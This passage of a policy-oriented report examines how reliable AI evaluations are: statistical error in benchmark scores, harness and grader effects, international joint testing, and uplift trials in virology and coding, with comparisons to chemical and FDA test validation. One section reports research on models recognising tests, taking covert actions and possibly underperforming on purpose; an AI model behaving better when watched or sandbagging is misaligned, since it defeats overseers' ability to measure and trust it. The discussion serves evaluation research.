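or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The threshold lies just inside it, so a model that would score 75% on the whole pool could have reached 80% through a lucky draw of questions. If the score stayed at 80%, the tester would need about 246 questions to exclude 75%. To exclude a threshold of 78%, the tester would need more than 1,500.

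Many benchmarks also contain groups of related questions, such as five about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so the group provides less information than five unrelated questions. A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within it. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five and $\rho$ is 0.5, this factor is 3. The standard error rises to 4.9 points and the interval widens to between 70.4% and 89.6%. The test then provides as much information as about 67 independent questions, and the tester would need about 740 questions grouped this way to exclude the threshold.

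Lawmakers could deal with this by deciding in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is uncertain. The model in the example has crossed the threshold if the score alone counts, but not if the whole interval has to lie above 75%.

### Accuracy on these questions or on all questions of the kind

In February 2026 NIST published a report on these calculations, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of the same kind.

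The interval from 74.5% to 85.5% is for generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the only source of error is variation between runs, so if the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. A law that named the benchmark and a passing score of 75% would therefore clearly cover the model. If the law instead applied the 75% threshold to the underlying ability, it would be unclear whether the model was covered, because the interval extends below 75%.

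Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty about generalised accuracy only to the extent that the model's failures are random. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, running the test ten times cuts the standard error from 2.8 percentage points to 0.9. If it always solves the same 160 questions and always fails the other 40, extra runs don't reduce the standard error, and the tester has to write new questions.

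Keller and colleagues separate these two kinds of variation with generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. Such a model assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on how able the AI system is and how easy the question is, and it treats the questions as random draws from a larger pool. In its simplest form, for system $i$ and question $j$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

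The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, $a_i$ is the system's ability, $u_j$ is the easiness of the question, and $\sigma$ is how much questions differ. Researchers can add terms for related questions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which compares language models' yes-or-no answers about 200 research papers, includes a random term for each paper, so that answers about the same paper can be correlated.

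Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, it hardly changed the models' estimated accuracy, but it did change the error bars. The usual calculation made the error bars for benchmark accuracy much too wide. Its error bars for generalised accuracy were valid, but wider than those from the mixed models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

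The method also showed where the errors came from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. To get a more precise score, a tester would probably gain more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the fallacy task. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as a bell-shaped spread of difficulty, and testers can only partly check these.

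### Running the same test again

In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of a family of Arabic-language models ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The largest variation was on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

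*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point for one model across three seeds. It warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions and the choice of questions is the larger source of error.

*DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark whose software can generate new questions, ran a more demanding check by testing eight models on 20 newly generated sets. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if each model scored the same on every set, was 0.949. This is good evidence that reasoning scores can stay nearly the same when the questions change, though all the sets came from the same generator and were at its easy level.

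Agents are less steady. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the team used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. The Princeton team ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which a model completes task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, its consistency is

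$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

A task that the model completes every time, or never, gets a consistency score of 1. A task it completes four times out of five gets only 0.36. Two models can therefore both have 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. A model that solves the same 80% of tasks on every run scores 1, while one that solves each task on four runs out of five scores 0.36.

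Consistency was low for all 15 models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The team also made tools fail at random and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the failures well, but some did noticeably worse with the new wording. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability here includes robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results. The team used only one harness for each benchmark, so some of the inconsistency may come from the harness.

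The researchers had already sent NIST earlier results from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the agency to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The final paper covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects a mistake that readers found in a preprint's account of the consistency calculation, but its main conclusion is the same.

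Inconsistency makes an AI agent less useful for work, but it may not make the agent much less dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Whoever sets a capability threshold therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the average attempt or to the best of several.

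### Changing the prompt, the harness or the provider

The wording of a prompt can determine a test's result. *Augur* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that had to choose one of five permitted actions. It scored 73% with the prompt its developers used in their product. With a generic prompt it scored 0%, because it replied with actions that were not on the list. This is an extreme case, since fine-tuning had tied the model closely to one format. The 0% did not measure the model's judgement, but a tester who saw only the score could easily have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

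Harnesses affect results on other benchmarks too. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same if testers repeated the exercise under other suitable conditions. On the nine benchmarks they studied most closely, rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84.

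They also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models. Agreement was highest, at 0.85, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and lowest, at 0.15, on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

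Adding tasks does little to solve this. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance due to real differences between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others, and $n_a$ the number of harnesses. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark can rise only to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}.$$

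If the two variances are equal and the tester uses two harnesses, the ceiling is 0.67. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. On every benchmark, the scores themselves were substantially less reliable than the rankings, which is more troubling for a regulator with a fixed threshold.

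Scores may also vary with the API provider, the company whose servers run the model. Two providers may offer nominally the same model on different hardware, or in a compressed version that uses less precise numbers. Published measurements of how much this changes scores are hard to find, partly because testers cannot see what a provider has altered. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the same 20 games, one in August 2026 and nine in September. The researchers found no change in any setting they could observe, but could not rule out hidden changes by the provider. They concluded that a difference of a few points between single evaluations is hard to interpret.

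None of these figures can be safely applied to another test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that variation between runs depends on the combination of model, tasks and test equipment, so a tester has to run each new combination repeatedly.

### Government institutes run the same tests

The most direct comparison between laboratories comes from an international network of government testing institutes, which began work in November 2024 and has since published a list of agreed practices. For a pilot that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

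| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. When they compared their code and the model's answers, they found that the gap came from different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number. With those aligned, Singapore's result came within 0.2 points of the American one.

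On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the effort spent on elicitation mattered, and the American team worked hardest on its instructions. The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, although each had a margin of error of less than half a point. If either institute had published its score alone, readers could not have known from the narrow error bar that another competent laboratory would get a very different result.

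The later exercises provide less evidence about differences between laboratories, because the institutes divided the work. In the second exercise, Singapore ran safety tests of two models in ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different computing environments. The institutes also agreed on prompts and software before starting a set of cybersecurity tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) found that this saved time it would otherwise have spent reconciling results.

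In the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two unnamed open models on hacking puzzles. They started from the same settings, and each institute then varied different ones. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report these results:

- **Prompt:** On the easier of two benchmarks, asking for more structured reasoning lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to about 62%. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt.
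- **Tools:** Removing one tool had little effect on success, because the models found ways around the loss. Without the Python tool, however, one model used 13 times as many tokens on the easier benchmark and the other 120 times as many.
- **Token budget:** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes.
- **Temperature:** Raising this setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39%. The other model's score barely changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.)
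- **Number of attempts:** Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

These effects can combine. A tester who removed the Python tool and set a tight token budget might have recorded a large loss of ability when the model only needed more tokens. Both models were weak by current standards, and Seah and colleagues warn that a limit that was generous for them could hold back a better model.

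### Agreement between graders

Many evaluations use a language model to mark the answers, and two of the network's exercises compared such graders with people. The second, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), found that the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often the model being tested had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

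AI agents were harder to grade. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one automated grader's results differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another's in 23% to 41%. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor, so not every mismatch was an error by the automated grader.

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree makes them look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. For graders with those pass rates, 85% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, or 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 on this scale for scores used to decide whether a company may deploy a model or has complied with a rule.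 In a survey of 55 papers on testing agents, Caban found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the share across the whole field may differ.

Adding questions to a test does not correct the error from a lenient grader. If a model answers 75% of questions acceptably and the grader wrongly passes a fifth of the bad answers, the model will score about 80% however long the test is. The automated graders in the third exercise tended to be more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

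A close match between laboratories can hide an error in the same way. By the end of the pilot, Singapore and the United States had almost identical scores for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. If Llama had memorised some of the answers, as some other models probably had, both institutes would have recorded the same inflated score. Their agreement means that a regulator in one country could reasonably use the other's figure, but it does not show how well that figure measures the model's abilities.

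## Studies that compare test scores with real-world outcomes

Two laboratories can agree on a model's score without knowing what the score predicts. Regulators care about what people do with the model outside the test, such as whether a beginner could use it to carry out dangerous laboratory work or how much faster it makes a company's programmers. The most direct evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Most uplift studies are randomised trials.

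In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of more than 40 experts, who listed predictive validity (whether a test forecasts performance in use) among the open research problems for AI agents. They warn that certifying agents based on benchmark scores will be hard to justify if the scores don't reliably predict how agents behave in use. In both biology and software, AI looked much less useful in the first large trial than it had on benchmarks.

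### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. That model was OpenAI's o3, which did better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026). A regulator in early 2025 could easily have concluded from these results that o3 could give anyone with access to it the help of an expert virologist.

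That summer Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a trial to see what beginners could do with such help (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Together, the participants' tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

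The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

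Each P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the models' favour if the models had made no difference. Only the last is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it deserves some caution because the team made many comparisons and because leaving out people who missed sessions can make the two groups less alike than random assignment made them.

The interval for the core tasks is very wide, so "no significant difference" does not establish that there was no uplift. The models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

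Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure. Other results also favoured the group with models, which got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These gains might matter to a regulator worried about a persistent attacker, even when few people finish in eight weeks.

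### Why the written test and the trial disagree

In a written test, the model gets a clear question from an expert, but a beginner using a model has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

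Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through laboratory work and that text conveys poorly, may be only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in one of the core tasks, where participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

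The Virology Capabilities Test had already given some reason to expect this. The model scored 43.8%, higher than the experts, but still got more than half the questions wrong. Outscoring virologists on this test therefore does not mean that a model is usually right, and a beginner would struggle to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Written tests look more useful for predicting work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models outperformed both beginners with only the internet and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. A ratio like this can exaggerate an effect when the comparison group does very badly. For example, a rise from 5% to 21% would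 be roughly a fourfold gain. The same test score might therefore support a claim that a model helps with planning and analysis, but give little support to a claim that it helps with laboratory work.

The Active Site trial has limits as a guide to policy. Its participants were beginners, and the review suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may gain differently, by using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Their situation is closer to Anthropic's CB-2 scenario, in which a capable team lacks a few rare specialists. The trial also used mid-2025 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice caused much of the gap between written test results and laboratory results, beginners might now do considerably better, but only a new trial could confirm this.

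Even a clear laboratory result would be only indirect evidence about the outcome that regulators fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found a stronger result, with models making beginners five times as successful. It is reasonable to expect the risk to rise less than the skill, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection.

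### A small trial that informed a release

Developers have begun to use uplift studies when deciding whether to release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, the developer's new model, and the others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Nobody did any laboratory work. The developer used the results as one input when assessing how much risk the release would add.

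The developer acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and that a single outlier had a large effect on the averages. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support that conclusion because every participant had a model, so the two groups could look equally similar whether both models helped a great deal or neither did. The comparison with Kimi K3 is relevant to the narrower question of whether Beam would make matters worse than they already were. But with 20 people, failing to find a difference is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

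### Software developers with and without AI

Coding benchmarks suggested in early 2025 that AI should save programmers a lot of time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix more than 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about an hour. METR then ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use it, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

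The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

That last figure should worry anyone who relies on people's impressions of how much a model helped. Anthropic's expert trials of Mythos 5.2 produced estimates of how long the same work would have taken without the model. The developers in METR's study made a similar judgement about their own work, in a field they knew extremely well, and were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Anthropic's estimates could still be right, since a much better model may have effects that nobody could miss, but METR's result is a strong reason to want a comparison group.

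The slowdown is compatible with the benchmark scores. SWE-bench checks whether a fix passes a set of software tests, but the people who maintain a project also care about readable code, documentation and whether a change fits the rest of the program. The developers in the trial accepted less than half of what the AI wrote, and spent time reviewing and correcting it. METR had warned against generalising from 16 people who knew their projects unusually well, since someone new to a project might benefit more. Many commentators still took the slowdown as proof that AI coding tools were useless or that the benchmarks were worthless.

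METR later tested this explanation more directly by asking maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the fixes. OpenAI's audit had found the opposite fault, tests so strict that they failed correct fixes. The two errors partly cancel out in a total score, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, or by the same amount for every model.

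### What the follow-up changed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the returning developers' result was very different from the earlier 19% slowdown.

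METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. For example, if all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving.

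METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were poor evidence of how much more. It began changing the experiment's design.

METR's October 2026 estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times applies to research at one company, Anthropic, not to programming in general. The original slowdown is a poor guide to what current tools do, because it was measured with models from early 2025. The size of the gain for an ordinary programmer remains uncertain, because METR's second trial had trouble recruiting a control group. The people who benefit most from the tools are the least willing to join one, and this problem gets worse as the tools improve.

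### Guidance on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft document on how to run uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The work has a wider purpose than biosecurity. In March, NIST (2026) said that research with an outside partner would inform voluntary standards for measuring effects such as gains in workers' productivity.

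Researchers outside government have also proposed rules. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow a framework of four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook on experiments and add a principle about transparency and repeatability. The four kinds are easiest to understand from the Active Site trial:

- **Statistical conclusion validity** is about whether the data can show an effect if one exists. This was the trial's main weakness, since only nine people completed the core tasks.
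- **Internal validity** is about whether the model caused any difference between the groups. Random assignment and assessors who did not know the groups make the trial strong here.
- **Construct validity** is less certain, because a harmless virus is a sensible substitute for a dangerous one but not a perfect one.
- **External validity** is also in doubt, because undergraduates who follow a study's timetable may behave quite differently from someone who is determined to do harm.

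The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. Active Site compared models with the internet, so its trial measured what models add to resources that everybody already has. Beam's developer compared its model with another one, which can at best show the added risk of one more release. Both comparisons are reasonable for a regulator to consider, but the second can look reassuring even when the existing model is already dangerous. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, a regulator relying on such comparisons could approve every one while the total risk grew.

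Researchers need to choose outcome measures just as carefully. Few beginners will finish a long and difficult procedure, so a trial that records only complete success discards most of its information. But if researchers record dozens of intermediate steps, they will probably find a difference somewhere, even if only by chance. Active Site handled this fairly well by registering its main measure and a partial milestone for each task before the results were known, and by describing its pooled estimate as exploratory.

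Trial reports should also account for participants who dropped out. Active Site counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks, and published a second analysis without them. Beam's developer excluded one participant who did not finish. Excluding one person could matter a good deal in a trial of 20 people, though it would matter little in a trial of 153. Readers also need to know exactly which model versions were used, whether the safeguards were on and how much training participants had in using AI, because otherwise a later trial with a different result is hard to interpret.

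### When a model recognises a test

Participants in a trial like Active Site's use a model much as they would outside the trial, asking for help with a real task over several weeks. Many other evaluations are easier for a model to recognise as tests, and a model that does so can behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions it was not supposed to take more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

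A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results much more than bad ones. A model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can misbehave, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Suppose that one model in ten would behave dangerously in use, and that a test catches 90% of such models and never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models instead recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 5.8%. The regulator sees the same pass in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence of safety in the second.

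Nobody knows the true figures for a current model, and they probably differ between kinds of test. The same reasoning applies to capability tests if a model deliberately does badly on questions about dangerous skills. There is less evidence that models do this without instructions than that they adjust how well they behave, but a threshold that depends on low scores is vulnerable to it.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, so that they can check whether a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. Evaluators now rely mostly on the model's written reasoning, when the developer lets them see it. Anthropic, which can examine a model's internal activity, found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Apollo Research argues that if a developer's own staff can make this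 kind of check, and can test a model while suppressing its awareness of the test, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

The argument is persuasive, because an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot separate the two explanations for good behaviour. But Apollo Research has an interest in the matter, since its main work is testing models for deception, and the methods it wants to use also need validating. A tool that detects awareness inside a model is itself a test that can raise false alarms and miss cases, and suppressing awareness might change a model's behaviour for some unrelated reason.

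### Cost, sample size and speed

Field tests and trials cost far more than benchmarks, and Tabassi and colleagues point out that this limits who can run them. With full attendance, participants in the Active Site trial would have spent a combined total of nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues report that earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

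Even 153 participants were too few. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two groups, the number of people each group needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on how often the researchers are willing to raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. Take a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each group then needs about 250 people, so the whole trial needs about 500, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Easier tasks would reduce the number, since more people would succeed, but they would also tell a regulator less about the hard ones.

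To show that a benchmark predicts uplift, researchers would need several trials, using models with different scores. One trial provides only one score and one outcome to compare, and Active Site's result cannot be matched cleanly to one model's score because participants could switch between models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and describe some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that keep a record of their versions. These would make it easier to repeat a trial with a new model and compare the results. Reanalysing old conversations, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, costs less than a new trial, but it can show only that the advice has improved, not what a beginner would have done with it.

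Trials are also slow. Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. If a trial on the same schedule had begun the day GPT-6 Astra was released, its results would still have been months away when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced that model.

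## How chemistry, medicine, forensics and car testing validate their methods

Regulators in other fields also depend on tests that take years to validate. Their rules require different amounts of evidence before a test is accepted, and all four fields below relied on some tests long before that evidence existed.

| Field | What a test must show | Who decides | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
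| Chemical safety | Results agree across laboratories and predict the harm | Member countries of the OECD | About eight years for a skin test |
| Medical devices | The tool is accurate enough for one stated use | The US Food and Drug Administration | Under five months for one tool; often years for similar tools in drug development |
| Forensics | The method works and the examiner applied it properly | The judge in each case | About a century for fingerprints |
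| Car emissions | The car stays within limits on a set procedure | Lawmakers and national approval authorities | Six years to add a road test |

### Skin tests without rabbits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for testing whether chemicals are hazardous. Its *Guidance Document 34* (2005), which deals with validating test methods and getting them accepted internationally, explains how a new test can be added to these guidelines. The test must be reliable, meaning that its results are reproducible within and between laboratories over time. It must also be relevant, meaning that it measures or predicts the biological effect of interest and is useful for a defined purpose. Relevance is close to what AI researchers call validity.

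The developers of a test first define the method, its scientific basis and the rule for interpreting results. They use a small preliminary study to improve the protocol. Several laboratories then run the final version on the same reference chemicals, preferably coded so that nobody testing them knows which is which. Independent reviewers examine the data, and the OECD's members decide whether to adopt the test.

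One example in the document's annex is a test of whether a chemical corrodes skin, which regulators used to determine by testing on rabbits. A technician puts the chemical on a layer of lab-grown human skin cells and measures how many survive. With a commercial skin model called EpiDerm, the chemical counts as corrosive if fewer than half the cells survive three minutes of contact, or fewer than 15% survive an hour.

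The EU's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests ran the main trial in 1996 and 1997, testing each method on 60 chemicals in three laboratories. A skin model called EPISKIN classified a little over 80% of the chemicals correctly. Another, Skin2, missed more than half of the corrosive ones and failed. EpiDerm, a later model, was similar enough to EPISKIN to need only a "catch-up" study with 24 chemicals. The OECD adopted the skin model test in 2004.

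A score of just over 80% may be better than it sounds, because the reference data came largely from animal tests that were themselves imperfect. If two tests are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in only

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

of cases. A new test exactly as good as the old one would then appear to be wrong 18% of the time. AI researchers have the same difficulty when they check an automated grader against people who make mistakes too.

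Many older chemical tests never went through this process. The OECD acknowledges that regulators accept long-established tests without formal validation by present-day criteria, and that its guidelines are largely based on such tests. Regulators therefore demanded more evidence for new tests than for the ones they already used. They could do this because the old tests protected people while new ones were being validated, but AI regulators have no comparable set of established tests.

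In slides for a US advisory committee, Zuang (2023) describes the principles of validation as universal but the process as behind the state of the art, partly because of new technologies such as miniature organs on chips. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the OECD is now revising that document and wants clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

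### A smartwatch in heart trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) validates a measuring tool for a particular use. Its *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) describes a voluntary programme for tools, such as questionnaires, computer models and laboratory tests, that help assess medical devices. The submitter must state the tool's context of use, including what it measures, who will use it, at what phase of a device's development, and when it should not be used. The submitter also proposes performance criteria before collecting the evidence. Broader uses may need more evidence. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, FDA reviewers should accept its results within that context without reassessing the tool.

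In December 2023 Apple submitted to the FDA a watch feature that estimates how much of the week a person spends in atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Apple proposed using it in trials of ablation devices, which treat the condition by scarring small areas of the heart. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* reports a study of 280 people who wore both the watch and a medical heart monitor. For 93% of them, the two estimates were within five percentage points.

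That result looks better than it is. In the FDA's breakdown by severity, 247 of the 279 measurements came from people who had no fibrillation that week or had it more than 95% of the time. Only six came from people who had it between 33% and 95% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about patients in that range. Among the 36 people with a previous ablation, the range of likely errors extended to 15.4 points, just over the preset maximum of 15.

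The FDA qualified the feature anyway in May 2024, but only as a secondary measure. The evidence was strong enough for a company to use the feature to compare groups of patients in a trial, but not to rely on it alone to show that an ablation device is safe or effective. The decision was quick because Apple had already done the study to get the feature cleared for sale.

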